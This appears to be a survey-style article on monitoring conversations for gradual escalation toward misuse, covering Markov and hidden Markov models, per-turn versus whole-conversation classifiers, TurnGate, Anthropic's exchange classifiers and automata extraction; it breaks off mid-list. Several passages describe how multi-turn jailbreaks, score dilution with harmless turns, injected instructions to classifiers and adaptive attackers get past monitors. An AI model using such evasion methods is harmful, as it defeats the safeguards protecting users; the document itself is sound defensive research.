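# Finite-state models of conversations for detecting gradual drift toward misuse

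## Turns, hidden states and finite-state models

A finite-state model of a conversation assigns each moment of an exchange between a user and a language model to one of a small number of states, and describes the conversation as a sequence of those states. Safety researchers are interested in such models because a user who wants harmful help can work toward it in steps that each look acceptable. A per-turn filter, which judges each message or reply alone, misses this gradual escalation. It is an open question whether a few states, drawn from the text or from the language model's internal activations, can show a conversation drifting toward misuse when no single turn does.

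### How a chat model receives a conversation

A turn is one user message together with the model's reply. *Conf-Guard* (2026), a method for halting a conversation before an unsafe reply reaches the user, represents a conversation of T turns as the sequence X1, Y1, ..., XT, YT, where each X is a user message and each Y is the reply to it. If the system withholds Y5, the conversation ends at turn 4, even though the model has written a fifth reply. A monitor may therefore have one more reply to judge than the user reads.

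Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* explains that software joins the messages of a conversation into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with special markers that show who is speaking, and the model continues that sequence. The model keeps no record of its own between turns. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on the company's Claude models send the full history with every request by default, although a beta feature lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short time.

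An operator who wants a monitor to carry a state or score from turn to turn has to store it and recognise when two requests belong to the same conversation. Developers can also write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, so the history in a request does not prove what the model replied.

### Hidden states and trajectories

As the model processes the sequence, it computes a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for every token at every layer of the network. Each of these vectors is a hidden state. Llama-7b has 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers for a single token, according to *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early framework for analysing language models through simpler abstract models. A monitor can use far fewer. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a system for raising an alarm before a model gives in, takes one vector of 3,584 numbers per turn,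 from layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. The monitor still needs white-box access, the ability to read the model's hidden states. The model's operator has this access, but an outside customer usually does not. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence that watches hidden states while the model writes, lists this need among its limitations.

What a hidden state contains depends on the kind of network. In a recurrent network, an older design, the hidden state at step t comes from the hidden state at step t−1 and the new input. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *RNNs and LSTMs*, a textbook chapter, write this as

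h_t = g(U h_(t−1) + W x_t)

where x_t is the vector for the new word, U and W are tables of weights that the network learned in training, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. The opening message can affect the tenth turn only through that one vector. The formula sets no limit on how far back the information may reach, but all of it has to fit.

Today's large language models instead use the transformer design, which computes each token's new vector at each layer from the previous layer's vectors for that token and all earlier tokens in the context. This step is called attention. At turn ten, the model can still access the opening message directly if it is still in the context.

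A recurrent network is already a state machine with an enormous number of states, because the current hidden state and the next word completely determine the next hidden state. Grouping similar hidden states gives a coarser machine of the same kind. With a transformer, two conversations can have the same hidden state at the monitored layer at the end of turn 3, receive the same message in turn 4, and still arrive at different hidden states, because the computation also uses earlier tokens, which differ. A table of transitions between a transformer's hidden states is therefore an approximation even before similar states are grouped, and only experiments can show how good it is.

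A trajectory is the sequence of such vectors over the tokens or turns of a conversation. Its points can also be text embeddings, which a separate encoder computes from the text. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) use these in *PsychoPass*, a study of the geometry of attack conversations. They embed each message separately, so only the order and spacing of the points reflect the history. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a monitor for attempts to extract private data from AI agents, records a hidden state at the end of each prompt, after the model has processed the whole history, so each point depends on everything before it. An advantage of embedding trajectories is that anyone with the text can compute them.

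Sorting the points into finitely many groups yields abstract states. *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025), a safeguard built on this idea, uses a clustering algorithm to group nearby vectors, with 32 groups by default.

### Automata, Markov chains and hidden Markov models

A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including a start state, and a rule that gives the next state for every combination of current state and incoming symbol. It accepts a sequence if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol, and rejects it otherwise. In a monitor, accepting a sequence can mean flagging it.

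Suppose a labeller marks every turn as plain or sensitive, and the model has three states: Calm, Watch and Alarm. The conversation starts in Calm. A sensitive turn moves it from Calm to Watch, another moves it from Watch to Alarm, and it never leaves Alarm. The designer must also choose what a plain turn does in Watch, which determines whether the earlier sensitive turn still counts. If a plain turn returns the conversation to Calm, the sequence plain, sensitive, plain, sensitive, sensitive reaches Alarm at turn 5. If the conversation stays in Watch, the same sequence reaches Alarm at turn 4, but a long harmless chat with two sensitive turns forty turns apart will also reach Alarm.

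A Markov chain replaces the fixed rule with probabilities. It has a finite set of states and a fixed probability for each move from one state to the next, regardless of what came before. These probabilities are usually estimated by counting recorded moves. Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a household agent in *ProbGuard*, a monitor for AI agents. Of 184 recorded moves out of the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen", 31 led to the state with the stove on, so the probability of that move is 16.85%.

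For a conversation, take the states Ordinary, Borderline and Harmful, with these invented probabilities for the next turn:

| Current state | Ordinary next | Borderline next | Harmful next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Borderline | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

From Ordinary, the chance of a Harmful turn within the next two turns is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. From Borderline it is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26. The main attraction of the method is that an operator could act on the 0.26 before anything harmful has appeared. The drawback is that the same 0.26 applies to a user who has just asked one delicate question and to a user who has returned to Borderline six times. This chain therefore cannot represent escalation that consists of repeated returns. The designer can add states ("Borderline for the third time"), but each one needs its own transition counts.

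In a hidden Markov model, the states still follow a Markov chain, but nobody observes them directly. What the monitor gets at each step is a noisy observation whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. The model therefore needs three sets of numbers: the probability of starting in each state, the transition probabilities, and the probability of each observation in each state. (The word "hidden" is an unlucky coincidence. A hidden state of a neural network is a vector that its operator can read; a hidden state of a Markov model is a supposed cause that one can only infer.)

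Let the two states be Ordinary and Steering, and let the observation be whether a weak per-turn filter gives a raised score. Raised scores occur in 10% of Ordinary turns and 40% of Steering turns. One conversation in twenty starts in Steering, an Ordinary conversation switches to Steering with probability 0.05 per turn, and a Steering one stays there with probability 0.9. After one raised score, the probability of Steering is about 17%. After two in a row it is 50%, and after three, 78%. If the third score is normal instead, the probability falls to 37%. Several raised scores together may justify an alarm even though no single one does. The states are discrete, but the monitor updates a continuous probability, so the hidden Markov model is close to a running score.

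*Multimodal Hidden Markov Models for Persistent Emotional State Tracking* (Ragu and Jonelagadda, 2026) applies such models to dialogue, though not to misuse. It infers emotional phases in 57 transcripts of medical consultations from scores for how positive and how agitated each utterance is. In the same transcripts, phases last 3.04 utterances on average with a standard hidden Markov model and 9.66 with a variant biased toward staying in the same state. There were no true phase boundaries to check against, so the paper uses labels from a language model as a reference. In misuse detection, an inferred phase such as "the user is now steering" would also depend on the modelling assumptions.

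### Token steps and turn steps

All of these models move in steps, and the literature uses the same vocabulary for steps of very different size.

| Work | One step | What the method records at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | a token | hidden states, compressed and grouped |
| Wei and colleagues | a token | one of 32 abstract states |
| *TrajGuard* | a token of the reply | hidden states during writing |
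| Yan and colleagues | a turn | one hidden state, before the reply |
| *NeuroFilter* | a turn | one hidden state, after the whole history |
| Ozmen and Majumdar | a message, so two per turn | a text embedding |
| Ragu and Jonelagadda | an utterance | scores for emotional tone |
| Wang and colleagues | an observed situation of an agent | which of several chosen conditions hold |

A state that persists with probability 0.9 per step lasts ten steps on average. That is half a sentence if the steps are tokens, but a fairly long conversation if they are turns. So a chain that describes well how a model moves through one reply may not describe how a user's behavior changes over many turns. In ReGA, "conversation level" means one prompt plus one reply, and by default the score uses only the last three abstract states of the token sequence. Good results at that level are evidence about detecting harmful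 exchanges, not about detecting gradual escalation.

Token steps and turn steps also yield different amounts of data. A ten-turn conversation with 300 tokens per turn supplies almost 3,000 token transitions but only nine turn transitions. A model with 32 states has 1,024 possible transitions, so it would take 114 such conversations to average one observation per possible turn transition. Models with turn steps therefore need either few states or many conversations.

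### AUROC, false positive rate and detection lead

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case as riskier than a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC needs no alarm threshold, so it is useful for comparing monitors that operators might set differently. But it depends on which two groups are compared. Ozmen and Majumdar compare attacks that succeed with attacks that fail, and a high AUROC on that task would not show that a monitor can tell attackers from harmless users.

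The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a monitor flags, and calculating it requires a threshold. Yan and colleagues report a rate of 0.079 on one of their benchmarks, or 79 false alarms per 1,000 harmless conversations. The rate per conversation can be much higher than the rate per turn. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless twenty-turn conversations, since 1 − 0.99^20 is about 0.18.

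Yan and colleagues define detection lead as the turn of the first harmful reply minus the turn of the first alarm. If the model first gives harmful help at turn 6, an alarm at turn 4 gives a lead of 2, and an alarm at turn 7 gives a lead of −1. In their system, an alarm with a lead of zero still blocks the harmful reply, because the monitor decides before the model writes it. A monitor that judges finished replies can do the same only if the operator holds each reply until the check is done. Lead means little without the false positive rate, because a monitor that flags everyone at turn 1 has the longest possible lead.

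### Three views of what to keep

Proposals for catching gradual escalation differ mainly in what they keep from earlier turns. Discrete-state monitors keep only the conversation's current state, out of a few abstract ones, and a table of what tends to follow. Running-score monitors keep a number or vector that accumulates weak evidence at every turn. Yan and colleagues do this with per-turn risk scores. Rereading monitors run a classifier over the entire conversation at each turn, because harmful intent may show only in the conversation's overall direction, as *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) argues.

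## What per-turn filters miss, and the case for rereading the whole conversation

Suppose a per-turn filter scores every turn from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful) and blocks at 0.5. A conversation scoring 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 passes. Each of the four decisions may be right on its own, but the filter discards each score before computing the next, so it never accounts for all four turns looking somewhat suspicious. Yan and colleagues found that when per-turn guardrails raise an alarm, they tend to raise it late.

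Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch this conversation, but it would also flag every harmless user who asks even one question that scores 0.4. The operator could instead combine the scores. If each score were an independent probability that the turn is harmful, the chance of at least one harmful turn would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.80. But scores within one conversation are not independent, and the same rule would give 0.88 to a harmless chat of twenty turns that score 0.1 each. A useful rule has to give weight to repeated suspicious turns without raising the score of a conversation just because it is long.

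### Averages and accumulation

An average does not penalise length, but it cannot raise an alarm that the per-turn filter missed. Let the turn scores be s_1 to s_n, the highest of them m, and the weights w_1 to w_n any positive numbers. Then

(w_1 s_1 + ... + w_n s_n) / (w_1 + ... + w_n) ≤ (w_1 m + ... + w_n m) / (w_1 + ... + w_n) = m

If no turn reaches the threshold, no weighted average of the turns reaches it either, however much weight the latest turns get. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), a paper on firewalls that sit between applications and language models, proves that when all turns score the same, the average equals that score at any length. With the paper's example weights, which rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, the four scores above average 0.34. An operator could set a lower threshold for the average than for single turns, so that the average could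 trigger an alarm even when no single turn does. But twenty turns at 0.3 would still score the same as one.

Corll proposes this formula instead:

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + 0.15 × (distinct categories − 1) + bonuses

The peak is the highest turn score. Turn scores come from text patterns in five categories, such as claims of authority or attempts to change the model's role, and a turn without a match scores 0. Three or more turns with rising scores add 0.2, and repeated near-identical messages add 0.7. The firewall caps the total at 1 and blocks the conversation at 0.7 or above. The example conversation scores at least 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, so the firewall blocks it. The calculation takes microseconds, whereas Corll puts the delay from calling a language model at 100 to 500 milliseconds.

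Despite its name, the formula uses the share of turns that are suspicious, not their number. Four matching turns out of four score as high as twenty out of twenty. If two of ten turns score 0.4 in the same category, the conversation scores only 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.49. A patient attacker can therefore lower the score by adding harmless turns. The formula also relies on harmless turns scoring exactly zero. A neural classifier that gives every turn at least 0.01 would raise the share to 1 for all users.

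The formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). The false positive rate is more informative than the recall, because 10,000 of the harmless conversations are real exchanges with ChatGPT from the WildChat collection. Corll assembled 579 of the attacks from sentences in single-message attacks, sorted into four of the categories that the firewall looks for, so the recall mainly measures how well the formula adds up matches when they are present. Recall is also sensitive to the constants. In tuning, it jumped from 77.4% to 89.8% when the persistence factor rose from 0.375 to 0.4, because a conversation in which every turn scores 0.3 then reaches exactly 0.7.

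Corll also tried two collections of attacks in innocuous language. Neither the formula nor the weighted average caught any of them, because no way of combining scores can help when every turn scores zero. Corll considers such attacks out of scope and leaves them out of the totals, but they are the closest match to gradual escalation in the study.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks compared

The failure matters most if attackers gain something by spreading a request over several turns. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attack prompts, compared single-turn and multi-turn prompts with the same harmful aims. The multi-turn prompts succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of turns rose from two to six. Some kinds of request that models mostly refused in one message succeeded much more often over six turns.

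The size of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn success rates is doubtful. The benchmark selected multi-turn prompts that had already succeeded against a set of test models, but took its single-turn prompts from a different generator. Success rates rose most in the categories where single-turn success was lowest, and those rates would probably rise somewhat in any second measurement. The automated judges are also unreliable. Human raters agreed with one of them on 13% of one model's replies and 91% of another's.

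Multi-turn attacks may instead have an advantage because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. Corll cites *Multi-turn jailbreaks are simpler than they seem* (2025), in which Yang and colleagues find that these attacks work about as well as retrying a single-turn attack. A gap that grows with the number of turns is consistent with both this explanation and the one that attackers succeed by combining harmless-looking pieces. A monitor could catch many of these attacks by counting suspicious attempts if retrying explains most of their success, but it has to understand how the pieces relate if the success comes from combining them.

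### Reading everything said so far

A classifier that receives the whole conversation at every turn can use relations between turns that per-turn scores miss, however accurate they are. For example, a user may ask separately about the ingredients, the conditions and the final steps of a dangerous process. Each question has ordinary uses, and the danger comes from one person collecting all three answers.

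The importance of an early turn may also become clear only later. A monitor that keeps a state or a running score has to select what to retain from turn 2 when that turn arrives, whereas a classifier that rereads the whole conversation still has the full text of turn 2 at turn 9. In principle, the rereading classifier can do at least as well as any other monitor that works from the text, because it receives everything from which a state or score could be computed. It is also easy to operate, because the history usually arrives with each request and the operator has no separate state to store.

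Several defences follow this plan. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains a separate moderator on human-labelled conversations. The moderator warns the main model about hidden intent, and attack success falls by 51.2%. *TRACE* (2026) builds a training example from each turn, containing the conversation up to that user message. It trains a model to extract cues, score two competing hypotheses and choose an action before it replies.

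However, a classifier with access to the history may not use it well. A classifier built on a language model is also vulnerable in a way that a formula is not, because, as Corll notes, an attacker can put instructions to the classifier in the text it has to judge.

### Encoding messages separately, then relating them

The obvious design joins all messages into one sequence and runs a transformer over it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, by Hu and colleagues at the security company Zscaler, aims to keep the benefit of this design with less computation. Attention compares every token with every other token, so 24 messages of 256 tokens each, or 6,144 tokens, require about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Processing the messages separately requires 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million.

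The detector first runs a pretrained text encoder on each message separately, producing one summary vector for the message and one vector for each token. A smaller four-layer network then relates the summaries to one another, using the order of the messages and who wrote each one. Every layer can also use the token vectors, so a single phrase from an early message can still affect the decision. The output is one probability for the whole conversation. The input excludes the final reply, so the decision could come before the user sees that reply.

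Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, including 5,856 attacks. It caught 92.1% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Its F1, the harmonic mean of recall (the share of attacks caught) and precision (the share of flagged conversations that are attacks), was 0.939. Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, caught 78.3% of the attacks, wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations, and had an F1 of 0.869.

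An ablation, which removed parts of the system but kept the training data the same, gives better evidence than the comparison with Claude that relating the messages to each other helps. Replacing the second network with a plain average of the message summaries cut recall from 92.1% to 75.6% and raised the false positive rate from 2.8% to 4.6%. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop in recall to the plain average giving every message equal weight, which dilutes the few telling ones. When the second network could relate the summaries but not go back to the tokens, recall was still 90.8%, but the false positive rate was 5.1%. Relating the summaries is therefore enough to catch most attacks, and going back to the exact words helps to clear harmless users whose conversations are similar overall.

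The benchmark is less convincing. About 55% of the attacks are synthetic, while most of the harmless conversations come from existing collections such as WildChat, so a classifier can gain accuracy by recognising the style of a source. The researchers removed duplicates between training and test data and added harmless conversations that resemble attacks, but those make up only about 15% of the harmless set.

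The detector also reads only the last 24 turns of a conversation, and only the first 256 tokens of each. In the paper, a turn is a single message, so 24 turns cover about twelve exchanges between user and model. Conversations in the benchmark average 9.3 messages, so the 24-turn limit rarely matters there. But if a user escalated over fifty exchanges, the detector would no longer see the start of the conversation.

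All the reported scores are for complete conversations. The paper defines a way to raise an alarm during a conversation, but it doesn't report how early this detects misuse.

### TurnGate and the turn that completes the harm

A monitor that acts during a conversation has to identify the turn at which to block, not just detect an attack. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes the first turn at which delivering the model's reply would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful aim. Blocking earlier refuses a user who has not yet received anything dangerous, and blocking later is useless because the user already has the information.

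Formally, let Suff equal 1 if the conversation so far, the new message and the model's draft reply together suffice for a capable person to achieve the aim g, and 0 otherwise. The target turn is

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(history, message t, draft reply t, g) = 1

and t* is infinite if this never happens. The definition depends on the replies, so two users can send identical messages and have different target turns, because one model answered in general terms and the other gave details. At each turn, the monitor, called TurnGate, reads the history, the new message and the draft, and either passes or blocks the draft. It does not know g.

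An automated attacker generated the harmful conversations by pursuing known harmful aims in chemistry and cybersecurity against a commercial model. It tried several possible next questions, kept the branches that made progress and backtracked when the model refused. After each reply, an evaluator that knew the aim judged whether the information was now enough to achieve it, and the first positive verdict set the label t*. The same procedure produced the harmless conversations, using harmless aims that share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones. The dataset has 8,000 conversations of each kind, from 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting requests. Conversations from the same request never appear in both the training and the test set.

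Training starts from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and has two stages. In the first, the model learns from the correct decision at each turn, and more serious mistakes count for more. In the second, reinforcement learning rewards it for passing drafts before the target turn, t*, and for blocking at t*. It penalises early blocks, missed targets and any block in a harmless conversation. An early block can still earn partial credit. Under the linear version of the rule, blocking at turn 3 when the target is turn 4 earns 0.75.

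The results on the test set, in percent, compare TurnGate with several alternatives:

| Monitor | Harmless conversations passed | Attacks blocked at t* | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reading history and draft reply | 82.6 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2, reading only the user's messages | 64.8 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
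| Qwen3-4B, trained with one label per conversation | 60.9 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| TurnGate after the first stage | 84.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| TurnGate | 83.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |

Llama Guard and the first GPT-5.2 monitor both received the full history and still missed most attacks. Rereading helps only if the classifier has learned what to look for. The labels also matter. With one label per conversation, the same small model blocked most attacks too early and interrupted 39% of harmless users.

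TurnGate stops 82.3% of attacks in time, if early blocks count as successes, but it blocks at exactly the right turn in fewer than half of the cases. Reinforcement learning reduced misses by 20.2 percentage points, with early blocks rising by 13.1 points and exact blocks by only 7.1. TurnGate also interrupts about one in six harmless conversations in the test. These were deliberately difficult cases, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but the test did not measure it.

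Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor must see the draft reply. Their argument follows from how they define harm, but the comparisons do not isolate the benefit of seeing the reply. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the replies than when it read only the user's messages, although it also interrupted fewer harmless users.

In a harder test, the researchers ran the automated attacker against the model with TurnGate in place and let it change course after each block. The attacker succeeded for 26% of the harmful aims with one round of five attempts and for nearly 68% with five rounds. Against a competing monitor, five rounds brought its success rate to about 77%. TurnGate therefore slows a determined attacker but does not stop one. An operator could suspend an account after repeated blocks, which this test does not allow for.

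TurnGate transfers poorly to new subjects. After training on chemistry alone, it missed 50.3% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% after training on cybersecurity. After training on cybersecurity alone, it missed 41.2% of the chemistry attacks, compared with 11.8% after training on chemistry. The paper calls the loss moderate, but the miss rate more than doubled in both directions. TurnGate transferred better when only the protected model changed. A version trained on conversations with GPT-5.2 also reduced attack success against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

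### When to judge, and what rereading costs

TurnGate needs the complete draft before it can decide, so the application cannot show the reply to the user word by word. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues for deciding before the model writes anything. In systems that let a model run code or call other services, a single reply can set off an irreversible action before a later check has finished. However, a monitor that decides this early cannot use the reply as evidence.

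*THRD* (2026) instead judges each reply after the user has received it and uses the verdict at the next turn, on the grounds that a single reply in a gradual attack is rarely a complete violation. The reply that completes the violation can therefore reach the user before it is judged.

*THRD* then merges the current risk, the history and the verdict on the last reply into one score that gives older evidence less weight. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), which uses four separate checks, objects that defences such as *THRD* and TurnGate reduce a conversation to a single score. The objection is stronger against *THRD*, because a sum of turn scores loses the relations between turns in a way that a network that receives all the text before outputting one decision does not.

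Rereading also repeats work. With 300 tokens per turn, a classifier that starts from the beginning each time processes 300 tokens at turn 1, 600 at turn 2 and so on. By turn 10, it has processed 16,500 tokens for a conversation of 3,000. By turn 100, it has processed about fifty times the length of the conversation. Software can avoid much of this repetition by storing intermediate results from earlier turns. An operator of the hierarchical detector, for example, could store the encoded messages and encode only the new one.

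Another way to save compute is to reread only where something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes small, fast classifiers that select content for a slower reasoning classifier to examine. In some cases, the slower classifier runs in the background while the user continues. This limits compute and delay, but a gradual escalation that the fast classifiers miss never reaches the slower one.

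### Classifiers in deployment

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a system that judges replies in context. Its earlier safeguard used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments, or by having the model answer in a code explained only in the input. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then evaluates the reply in the context of the conversation, in small batches of tokens as the model writes it. The application can therefore stream the reply and stop it partway.

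The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the earlier pair. The team offset this increase in two steps. First, a smaller classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one. Second, the final system replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the protected model's hidden states and needs almost no extra compute. When the probe's score is high enough, an external classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

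| System | Cost relative to the earlier pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system adds little computation and refuses few queries. It ran for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records what a classifier would do without acting on it. The probe sent on about 5.5% of the traffic. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, puts the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The paper gives a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it defines as the share of all queries refused, whereas the summary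 describes that figure as refusals of harmless queries.

The vulnerability rate fell from each system to the next, but the counts are too small for the exact ratios to mean much. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would yield about four, and two or fewer would occur by chance roughly one time in five. The final system had one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, and no tester found a method that worked on all eight target questions.

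This work supports judging a reply together with what came before it, but it provides less evidence about gradual escalation. Cunningham and colleagues report no separate results for attacks that develop over many turns, and the weaknesses that led to the new design can occur within a single long message.

Long contexts are a problem in their own right. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested probes that look for cyberattack requests in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that probes trained on short texts did poorly on long ones. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens, so a harmful passage of 50 tokens in an input of 10,000 barely changes the result. Their remedy is to take the highest token score for each of several learned features and add these up, so that harmless text cannot dilute a strong signal.

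The remedy helped with long inputs, and the findings informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini. A combined system that sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though with wide error bars. Kramár and colleagues state that they have not fully solved multi-turn conversations, and that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt. Taking a maximum can also miss gradual escalation, because it finds the single most suspicious place, and a conversation of uniformly mild steps may not have one.

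OpenAI has approached the problem mainly by training the model that talks to the user. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that in long test conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. The post gives no starting levels, so the 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

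The same update addresses risk that spans separate conversations, where a classifier would miss the earlier signs even if it reread the entire current conversation. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT receives them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The notes cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, the focus of most research on gradual escalation toward misuse.

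## Extracting automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network that classifies conversations is already a state machine, but each of its states is a long vector that people can't interpret. The goal of extraction is to build a finite automaton that gives the same classifications as the trained network. An auditor could then see from the automaton whether an ordinary turn clears earlier suspicion, or how many sensitive turns trigger an alarm.

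Researchers developed extraction methods using networks trained to recognise formal languages. A formal language is a set of sequences over a fixed alphabet, and the network accepts or rejects each sequence it is given. A language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the sequences in it.

### Cutting the state space into cells

In the early 1990s, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 strings of zeros and ones (*Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*). A program had labelled the strings with a random ten-state automaton, which the researchers did not look at. To recover the automaton from a trained network, they divided each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal parts, which splits the space of possible activations for N neurons into q^N cells. Starting from the cell that contained the network's initial state, they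 fed in each symbol, noted which cell the network moved to, and counted every new cell as a new state. A standard algorithm then merged the redundant states.

With q = 2, networks of 6 and 10 neurons have 64 and 1,024 cells, and the method recovered the ten-state automaton from both. The trained networks made errors on up to about 1% of the 65,535 strings of length 15 or less, while the extracted automaton made none. But other values of q often gave automata with more than 100 states. The researchers therefore preferred a small automaton that reappeared across runs and values of q.

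The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons. With fifty neurons, splitting each neuron's range in two gives 2^50 cells, about 10^15. The search visits only cells that the network reaches, but with so many cells, nearly every new sequence can land in a new one. Clustering methods such as k-means eased the problem, according to *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017). However, the analyst has to choose the number of clusters before extraction starts, and the method cannot detect that the number was too small.

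Kolen's *Fool's Gold* raises a more basic objection. Two hidden states count as the same automaton state only if every possible continuation produces the same outputs from both, and nearby hidden states do not always meet this condition. Kolen ran a three-unit network from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the points lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and by the fiftieth they had spread across the whole region that the network visits. Dividing the hidden states into smaller cells only delays the split. Kolen concedes that this may not matter if the automaton replaces the network. An operator who used the automaton as the monitor would need it to classify conversations correctly, whether or not it matched the network.

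### Finding states by their behavior

Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, from 1987, tells states apart by what happens after them, which is how Kolen insists states should be defined. It does not use vectors. L* needs a "teacher", which is any system that can answer two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given sequence is in the language. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, requests a counterexample, a sequence on which the automaton gives the wrong verdict.

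L* keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each "experiment", a continuation that it appends to the history. Each entry is 1 if the teacher accepts the combined sequence and 0 if not. Histories with identical rows count as one state until some experiment separates them. Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026), in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean*, a computer-checked proof of the algorithm, give the two conditions that the table must meet before L* proposes an automaton:

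- The table is closed if extending any chosen history by one symbol gives a row that some chosen history already has. Every transition then leads to a known state.
- The table is consistent if two chosen histories with equal rows still have equal rows after the same next symbol. Each transition then leads to only one state.

Let a stand for an ordinary turn and s for a sensitive one, and suppose the rule is to raise an alarm after two sensitive turns, with any number of ordinary turns in between. L* starts with the empty history and no continuation. The empty history, a and s all raise no alarm, so every entry is 0 and the first hypothesis has a single state that never raises an alarm. The teacher returns the counterexample ss.

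L* now adds s and ss to its chosen histories. The empty history and s both have the entry 0, but one more s turns them into s and ss, with entries 0 and 1. The table is inconsistent, so L* adds s as an experiment:

| History | Alarm now? | Alarm after one more s? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 1 |
| ss | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 0 |
| sa | 0 | 1 |
| ssa | 1 | 1 |
| sss | 1 | 1 |

The table has three different rows, (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1), which correspond to the states Calm, Watch and Alarm in the earlier example. The table is closed and consistent, and the second hypothesis is correct. The row for sa equals the row for s, so an ordinary turn leaves the conversation in Watch. If the monitor returned to Calm instead, the sequence sas would raise no alarm and the row for sa would be (0,0). Querying sas therefore shows whether a user can cancel the effect of a sensitive turn by following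 it with an ordinary one. Filling the table requires querying 11 distinct sequences and uses no recorded conversations.

### Using the network as the teacher

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained recurrent network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy, because the method only has to run the network on the sequence. Equivalence queries are hard, because there are infinitely many sequences to check. The method approximates the check by dividing the network's state space into a few cells and comparing the resulting machine with the hypothesis:

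1. All hidden states start in a single cell.
2. The method follows the network and the hypothesis through the same sequences, shortest first, and records which hypothesis state goes with each cell. It explores further only from the first hidden state it finds in a cell.
3. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a sequence, that sequence goes to L* as a counterexample.
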